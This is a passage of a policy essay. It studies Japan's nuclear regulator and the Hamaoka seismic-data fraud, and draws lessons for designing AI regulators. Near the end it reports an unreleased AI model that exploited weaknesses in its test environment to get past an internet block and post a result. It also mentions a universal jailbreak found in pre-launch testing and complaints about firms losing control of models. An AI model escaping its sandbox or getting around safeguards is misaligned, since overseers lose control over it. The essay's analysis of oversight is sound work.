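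The old deadline may have been unrealistic, since only Ohi 4 of the twelve reactors that have the facility got it on time. Critics who responded to the Authority's draft in June said companies should finish the facility before they start a reactor, and that the regulator was giving way to the companies. The new starting point does seem odd, because a reactor needs protection from attack as soon as it runs, however long the builders have had. Onagawa 2 will now have had about eight years from the approval of its construction plan. The Authority had already moved the starting point once, in 2015, when it dropped a common deadline of July 2018.

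The extension covers only reactors whose old deadline had not passed, so the rule still has some force. TEPCO missed the deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 in October 2025 and now expects a further delay of more than a year in starting the reactor because the facility is behind schedule, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

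### The Hamaoka fraud

The Hamaoka plant is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, close to where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015. For each reactor, the company had to establish the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. A higher figure can require years of expensive reinforcement.

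Engineers estimate this shaking with earthquake simulations, which give different seismic waves under different calculation conditions. Chubu told the Authority that it had generated 20 waves and used the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had picked the representative wave first and then chosen 19 others that made it look average.

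A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a single number, the peak acceleration in gal, describes each wave, and that the company has to submit five waves instead of 20. It generates ten:

800, 850, 900, 950, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,250, 1,300, 1,400

The average of all ten is 1,075, so the representative wave should be 1,100. But an engineer who wants 900 can submit it with 800, 850, 950 and 1,000. The average of those five is 900. The plant would then have to withstand 18 per cent less shaking. A reviewer who repeats the calculation will find no mistake, and would need to see the five waves the engineer left out to detect the problem.

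Chubu's staff had started with a cruder method. nuclear-news' *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026), a repost of a Kyodo story, describes the company's own March 2026 report. At first the staff generated many sets of waves, each with its own representative wave, and selected one set. In 2018 they began to choose the representative wave deliberately and fit the others to it.

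A committee of outside lawyers, whose report Chubu published on 14 September 2026, examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. It had too few records to judge the other 17, Xinhua later reported. The committee concluded that the manipulation had begun by about 2012. An unnamed source told Kyodo that it may have begun after an August 2009 earthquake shook Unit 5 beyond some of its design limits. If so, NISA may also have relied on selected data when it approved that reactor's safety in late 2010.

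The committee did not directly link Chubu's president or chairman to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team for the slow review, and this may have pushed staff into the manipulation. Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised inside the company in 2019 and 2021. *「独自の正当化理論が存在していた」* (CBC News, 2026) highlights the committee's finding that those responsible had developed their own theory to justify what they did.

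The Authority learned of the fraud from a whistleblower and began to investigate in May 2025. It later heard from an outside source that Chubu had kept manipulating data after that. The Authority suspended the review in December 2025, and Chubu made the matter public on 5 January 2026. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports that in September the company's president and chairman announced their resignations and the company filed to withdraw both applications. Chubu intends to apply again. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), a Jiji Press story, adds that the company disciplined seven former executives in November. By 1 December the Secretariat had rated the violation at the most serious of four levels, and Japanese media expected a penalty before the end of the year.

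### What the fraud says about the Authority

This case was closer to the falsified inspection records of 2002 than to NISA's handling of the tsunami danger. The regulator could see only what the company chose to submit, and holding the meetings in public did not help, since the audience saw the same 20 waves. Nothing suggests that the Authority's officials knew of the misconduct and ignored it, so this was not capture in the sense that applied to NISA. In *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで*, a blog post on the lawyers' report, Wakasugi (2026) notes that the report's list of causes includes features of the system that made misconduct hard to detect.

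One obvious remedy is for the Authority to run its own simulations. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, called for this on 24 November 2026, and the Authority declined, according to *Akahata*. Running independent calculations for every application would take scarce specialists and make slow reviews slower. But that is a reason to use spot checks, which would still give companies less reason to cheat because they would know their work might be checked. The Authority could also require companies to hand over every wave they generate or to fix the calculation conditions in advance. It took an informant to catch Chubu, and punishing it will deter other companies only if they expect to be caught too.

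The Authority then damaged its record on openness. According to *Akahata*, Tatsumi complained on 3 December that the Secretariat had used AI to alter documents about Hamaoka before giving them to a member of the Diet, and the Secretariat apologised.

### What researchers have found

Matsuura tested whether the Authority had stayed independent under Abe, whose party had promised in 2012 to aim for a decision on every reactor within three years. The study found that two of the commissioners Abe chose had received donations from nuclear organisations, had students who went to work for those organisations and had sat on related bodies. One was Yamanaka, now the chairman, who had received nearly 15 million yen over three years, more than half of it from the public Japan Atomic Energy Agency. In 2019 former officials of the old industry ministry held 18 of the Secretariat's 33 senior posts, and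 nine of the ten in the department that reviews reactors.

Matsuura then counted the number and length of review meetings each month from July 2013 to March 2020, to see whether they fell when new commissioners arrived. Both dropped sharply after a change of commissioners in September 2017 but recovered by mid-2018. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist, had demanded strict earthquake measures, but his departure in 2014 did not reduce the time spent on earthquakes and tsunamis. This is fairly good evidence that Abe's appointments did not speed up the reviews. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the reviews, because a meeting at which Chubu presented rigged data counts the same as any other.

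In *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority*, Florentine Koppenborg of the Technical University of Munich uses process tracing, which means following a case step by step to find what caused the outcome. Drawing on documents and interviews in Japanese and English, she attributes the Authority's ability to resist pressure to its independence from the rest of the bureaucracy and the expertise it built up in-house. That independence is hard to reconcile with Matsuura's count of former ministry officials, unless the no-return rule changed how they behaved. It may have, but the informal meetings of 2022 are a reason to doubt it. Hamaoka also suggests that the Authority's expertise had limits, at least where it could not see the underlying data.

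*Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020), which draws partly on interviews in Tokyo in May 2019, examines whether the reform was incremental or radical. It finds the Authority's approach to restarts robust, despite early scepticism, but does not settle the larger question because the industry's future was still uncertain. It also attributes much of the Authority's style to its chairman's personality. If that is right, the law deserves less credit, and a different chairman could make the Authority much more lenient without any change in the rules.

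*Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya 2018), co-written by the former chairman of the Diet commission, calls the changes "cosmetic" and argues that the structures of capture remain. Some of its evidence is strong. The Diet had done little to monitor the new regulator, and in 2016 an IAEA team found that inspectors could not react quickly or go where they wanted. But a new inspection system gave inspectors free access to plants in 2020, and by then the Authority had kept most of the country's reactors shut for years. The criticism therefore applies better to the supervision of the Authority than to the Authority's own decisions.

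### The charge of over-strict regulation

Others complain that the Authority is too strict. Suzuki, in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of the ten-year inquiry, argues that its independence has turned into isolation. He objects to "homework style" regulation partly because of its cost. George Apostolakis, a former member of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the inquiry that the Authority was "really killing the industry". Suzuki also worries about safety. Executives said that once a plant meets the requirements, neither the company nor the Authority sees a need to improve it further. And a company that the public does not trust can hardly ask for a more sensible rule at a public meeting.

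Shunichi Tanaka, the first chairman, defended the public meetings by saying that private ones would arouse suspicion and that operators "couldn't say anything peculiar" with people watching. The Hamaoka case shows that he was too optimistic. Suzuki also cites press reports that commissioners and officials had agreed on a volcanic ash policy in private before the public session. If those reports are correct, the Authority did not always follow its own principle of openness.

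Suzuki would prefer the "objective-driven" style, with more dialogue. This might well produce better ideas than a fixed list of requirements, but it would make the regulator rely more on the companies' own analysis, the kind of analysis that Chubu falsified. Before adopting this style, the Authority would need a much better way to check that analysis.

The long reviews have been expensive. Japan had 48 gigawatts of nuclear capacity before the accident, and only 8 were running in late 2019. Matsuura's figures imply that, for the nine reactors that had restarted by early 2020, the review took about 1,120 of the average 1,290 days between application and restart. In that time, a one-gigawatt reactor running 80 per cent of the time would produce about 21 billion kilowatt-hours, which Japan largely had to replace with imported fuel. Koppenborg, in *Japan’s Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of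 Safety Governance*, adds the cost of safety upgrades and lawsuits against restarts, and argues that these costs split the pro-nuclear camp.

It is harder to say how much of this a faster review would have saved. Companies were rebuilding their plants while the Authority reviewed them, and many could not have restarted much earlier. Tokai 2 received its main permit in September 2018 and is still shut. In October 2026 its owner postponed the end of the safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, mainly because of defects such as gaps in a sea wall's concrete foundations, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026).

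## What the Japanese case offers the design of AI regulators

Writers on AI regulation seldom mention Japan's nuclear regulators. At least two papers from 2025 use the Fukushima accident as a warning, but they do not describe the Authority's design. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japan's governance before 2011 encouraged "automated decision making" and "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems could persist as long as everyone followed the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues worry that AI companies could repeat this pattern when they use their most advanced systems internally, where regulators cannot see them. They want the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks to include guidance on avoiding it and to make companies document how they trade off risks against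 each other.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) focuses more on what happened to the industry after the accident. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, so one company's accident hurt all the others. The paper argues that AI developers face a similar collective risk.

Writers on AI governance discuss the American nuclear regulator more than Japan's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and it does not mention Japan's regulators. Some of the works on domestic safety treat the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints, and several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate. An opinion piece in The Hill describes Japan's Authority as patterned after the US NRC, though not a clone of it. But Japan also offers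 a record of what happened after legislators replaced a captured regulator. AI writers have made little use of it, so most of the comparisons below are inferences from the Authority's history.

### Which ministry

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advised Canadian legislators not to put an AI regulator under a single ministry. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that ISED, Canada's innovation department, aims to grow the economy through technology, whereas AI governance also has to cover harms and national security. He admitted he did not know how to arrange this. NISA's history supports his advice, because its officials weighed residents' safety against their own ministry's fuel programme.

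The United States has so far moved towards an arrangement close to the one that Japan abolished in 2012. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) says that the department traditionally promotes industry's interests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and that all three would put a new regulator in Commerce.

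The Commerce Department has not always been lenient. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the government lifted them only after informal negotiations. This is limited reassurance, because NISA gave way mostly on slow technical matters that few people were watching, and a department that is harsh in a public crisis can still give way on such matters.

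Finding a neutral home for an AI regulator would also be harder. Japan could house its nuclear regulator under the Environment Ministry, which had no mandate to promote nuclear power, but AI is useful to almost every part of a government, including the armed forces. Thomas finds a drawback in each of several American candidates. The Securities and Exchange Commission lacks the technical expertise, the Energy Department lacks a regulatory culture, and a new agency could take years to set up. He settles on the Commerce Department, arguing that any supervisor will now follow the party in power wherever it sits. That may be true of large political questions, but officials also absorb their department's priorities, whichever party runs it.

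Even a regulator inside the Commerce Department could adopt one of the Authority's disclosure rules and publish records of its meetings with officials whose job is to promote AI.

### Who can dismiss the regulator

Japanese law protects the Authority's commissioners from dismissal at will, a protection the US Congress can no longer give the head of an ordinary federal regulator. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to restrict such dismissals. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

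The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, voting five to four to keep its governors' protection from removal without cause (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). The majority relied on a tradition of independent monetary policy (Jones Day, *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies*, 2026). AI regulation has no such tradition, so Mukunda expects that the leaders of an AI agency would not get this protection (*AI has no future without credible regulation*, 2026).

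The Federal Trade Commission's formal structure was much like the Authority's. It had five commissioners on fixed, staggered terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. If Congress copied the Japanese law today, the president could dismiss all five members of the new commission as soon as they took office.

Even without such a commission, recent events at CAISI show how unstable the leadership of a body under political control can be. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its original choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall then resigned from the post after about three months. Ordinary staff may also become less secure. Mukunda describes a new rule that lets the administration reclassify 50,000 career civil servants and remove their protection from dismissal. Opponents are challenging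 the rule in court. If it survives, an official could be dismissed for reporting that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

Congress could still require an AI agency to publish its votes, dissents and reasons, as the Authority did when Akira Ishiwatari voted against its part of the 60-year rule. A president could fire a dissenter anyway, but only after the public had seen the dissenter's reasons. This is much weaker than protection from dismissal. Other countries do not face this obstacle, because the ruling binds only the United States.

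Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would instead have the standards set outside government, as accountants did with theirs. In 1973 professional bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards. It operated as a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. From 2001 the members of its successor worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto, but only over appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the successor body's standards.

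Separating board members from their firms is an improvement on what happened in Japan, where the power industry helped develop NISA's method for estimating tsunamis. But a standards board alone cannot stop a dangerous model. Gadinis also wants auditors to check whether companies follow the standards, but somebody would still need the power to act when companies do not.

### Pay and careers

NISA deferred to the operators largely because the operators understood the plants better. An AI regulator would have the same problem, with a much larger pay gap. Mukunda contrasts a researcher who earns $1.5 million with a government job that pays $150,000. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for good AI engineers. At that rate, a hundred engineers would cost $100 million a year, about a sixth of the Authority's reported first annual budget. A government could afford this, but Thomas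 points out that Congress does not pass laws that let civil servants earn so much. According to Mukunda, much of CAISI's technical staff has already left.

Brookings distinguishes capture from two other kinds of regulatory failure, a lack of resources and poor management or expertise. A regulator that cannot hire competent testers could fail even if nobody on its staff favours the companies. Independence rules may make hiring harder by shrinking the pool of recruits, as some critics of Japan's no-return rule complain.

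That rule would also miss the main danger for an AI regulator, whose specialists are more likely to leave for an AI company than for another ministry. A permanent ban on such moves would probably put off most good candidates, since they would be giving up most of their future earnings. With no restriction, testers would be judging companies they hope to join. A waiting period on full pay seems a reasonable compromise. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) proposes making evaluation a profession with stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships for people who commit to public service.

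Regulators also hire experts from industry, a practice the Japanese call *amaagari*, or "ascent to heaven". Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned, six months before the Authority opened, that NISA had probably become over-reliant on such experts and that legislation alone could not produce independent ones. A complete ban on such hiring would be a mistake in AI, because few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model. Japan's rule for commissioners is more sensible. It excludes current employees of nuclear operators but not former ones, so it would not have ruled out someone with Burns's background.

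Thomas proposes that companies lend employees to the committees that draft an AI regulator's technical rules. This would keep the rules up to date, but it resembles the practice that CNIC criticised at the Authority, and companies' shared interests matter most when general rules are being drafted. It would be safer for the regulator's own staff to write the drafts and for company engineers to comment on them publicly.

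### What the regulator gets to see

The Hamaoka fraud is probably the part of the Japanese case that is most useful for AI regulation. Chubu Electric chose which simulations to submit, and so deceived a regulator that was legally independent and held its reviews in public. An AI developer could similarly test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks under ten different set-ups and report only those in which the model did badly.

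An AI regulator with access to a model can run it to see how it behaves, an advantage over the Authority, which could not test Hamaoka with a real earthquake. Outsiders already do some of this testing. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies.

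However, Nguyen and colleagues note that companies grant such access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes embarrassing findings may therefore worry about losing access to the next model. Nguyen and colleagues would put access and several years of funding in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

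Access also needs to cover models that companies have not released. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was instructed to post a result on GitHub, although its test environment blocked the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment, and then posted the result. The public knows about this because OpenAI wrote about it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

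Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The evaluators could see much more than the Authority saw at Hamaoka, but they would work every day alongside the people they oversee, so the government should probably rotate them between companies. The other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has an obvious reason to be lenient.

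Even with better access, a regulator would not see everything and may depend on insiders for the rest, as the Authority did at Hamaoka. Thomas proposes that each AI developer appoint a safety officer, and that these officers form a committee with direct access to the regulator's board. The officers might also need a licence from the regulator to sign off evaluations. At Chubu, a worried engineer could have gone to such an officer instead of the managers who dismissed internal warnings, provided that those managers did not control the officer's promotion.

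### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of AI regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by American brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for those firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas had suggested a similar body for AI in April, and Google had adopted the idea in June.

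In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the new body to set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and check for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

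The proposal is strongest on expertise. Industry money could fund salaries that Congress would not, and Hassabis says the funding must be large enough to attract first-rate specialists and buy the computing power for large-scale tests. The proposal also gives board members some protection from dismissal, because the president could not remove the members of a private board. Thomas considers this a major advantage after *Slaughter*. He adds that Congress has used supervised private regulators before, in futures trading, electricity reliability and horse racing. Kahn thinks that a body with voluntary testing and no cost to taxpayers may be the most the current administration will accept.

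This independence has limits, though. American courts do not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency could also veto board members and would approve the budget. A president who controls that agency could therefore put a lot of pressure on the private board without dismissing anyone.

The proposal is weaker on independence from the companies. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts by giving public members a majority on its board, currently 12 to 10. But Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that public members can develop their own conflicts of interest. They would separate writing standards, building shared test equipment and evaluating models. Companies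 could pay for the equipment, but no industry money would go to the people who define what counts as safe. Thomas prefers a levy on providers of computing power, which would make the body less dependent on any one developer.

FINRA's own record also gives some reason for concern. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labeled no brokerage "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but a former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that FINRA's fines are too low. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, draws the lesson from finance that self-regulators can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

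Japan's history makes two details of Hassabis's plan look worse. First, the body would develop its initial tests in consultation with the companies and only later write secret tests of its own. In Japan, the operators wrote the justification for ignoring long blackouts, and it stood for 18 years. Second, the tests would start out voluntary. Japan's preparations for severe accidents also started out voluntary, and they were still voluntary when the tsunami came. Hassabis says formal requirements "could quickly follow" but sets no date. Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but called for a precise plan to make them mandatory. A law could do this by setting a date after which the tests become compulsory unless Congress votes otherwise.

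The best evidence for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry used its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to press plants to improve. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how the institute got two top executives at one plant's owner fired by leaking damaging information to the US NRC. But the institute's influence depended partly on a public regulator that could revoke licences. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His proposal is compatible with Hassabis's, and the American nuclear example suggests that Hassabis's body would work better with an agency like Amodei's behind it.

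Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to see the body operating before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In September, Senate majority leader John Thune said that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, while President Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). The December bills would create a government regulator instead of Hassabis's private one.

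### How far the analogy holds

Hatz collects the arguments of critics of nuclear analogies, who object that AI is general-purpose software, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Some of these objections apply mainly to comparisons with nuclear weapons, and Kierans and colleagues chose civilian nuclear power partly to avoid them. TEPCO, like many AI developers, was a company. Detection is also less of a problem for a domestic regulator, which usually knows who the leading AI developers are.

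The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is stronger. The Authority can concentrate on a fairly well-defined kind of failure, the release of radioactive material, and on the equipment that prevents it. An AI model can do harm in many unrelated ways, and the harm depends largely on who uses it. Limiting the regulator to catastrophic risks, as Hassabis proposes, would make the job more manageable. But Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

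AI also changes much faster than reactors do, so a model would be obsolete by the end of a review as long as the Authority's. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring them continuously, instead of certifying a model once. This makes sense, but it would again make the regulator depend on company records, so it needs spot checks. Speed can also help a regulator, because a company can update a model on its own servers far more cheaply than a utility can reinforce a reactor, so backfitting should cause less resistance. Backfitting would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

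A more difficult problem is that there is no settled way to show that a frontier model is safe. Japan's regulators neglected precautions that engineers already understood, such as backup power. In AI, Nguyen and colleagues say, benchmarks quickly become too easy and test results often come without any measure of uncertainty. This matters most for the burden of proof. The Authority placed that burden on the operator at Tsuruga, and some of the works Hatz reviews propose a similar rule for AI, requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set threshold. With today's tests, a strict version of the rule might block every new frontier model, while a loose one might let companies meet it with weak evidence. People who think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely may accept the strict version, but the Japanese case can't be used to estimate that likelihood.

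Japan also reformed only after a disaster, when the public had seen the harm weak regulation could do. A reactor could not restart without the Authority's approval, so the Authority could keep it off by not finishing its review. If an AI regulator's tests were voluntary, a company could release a model while the regulator was still working. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but it is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything so strong without a disaster. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a consensus as elusive in September, even after a summer of AI incidents.

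Hatz replies to the critics that a cautionary lesson does not require two technologies to be closely alike. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI can also be useful, because the reason may point to a better policy. This is a good defence of the warnings from Japan, because a company that selects its own evidence can mislead a regulator about an AI model as easily as about earthquake risk. It is a weaker argument for copying Japan's remedies, which need similar conditions to work. There is also only one Authority, so nobody can check how it would have behaved if the reactors had still been running when it opened.
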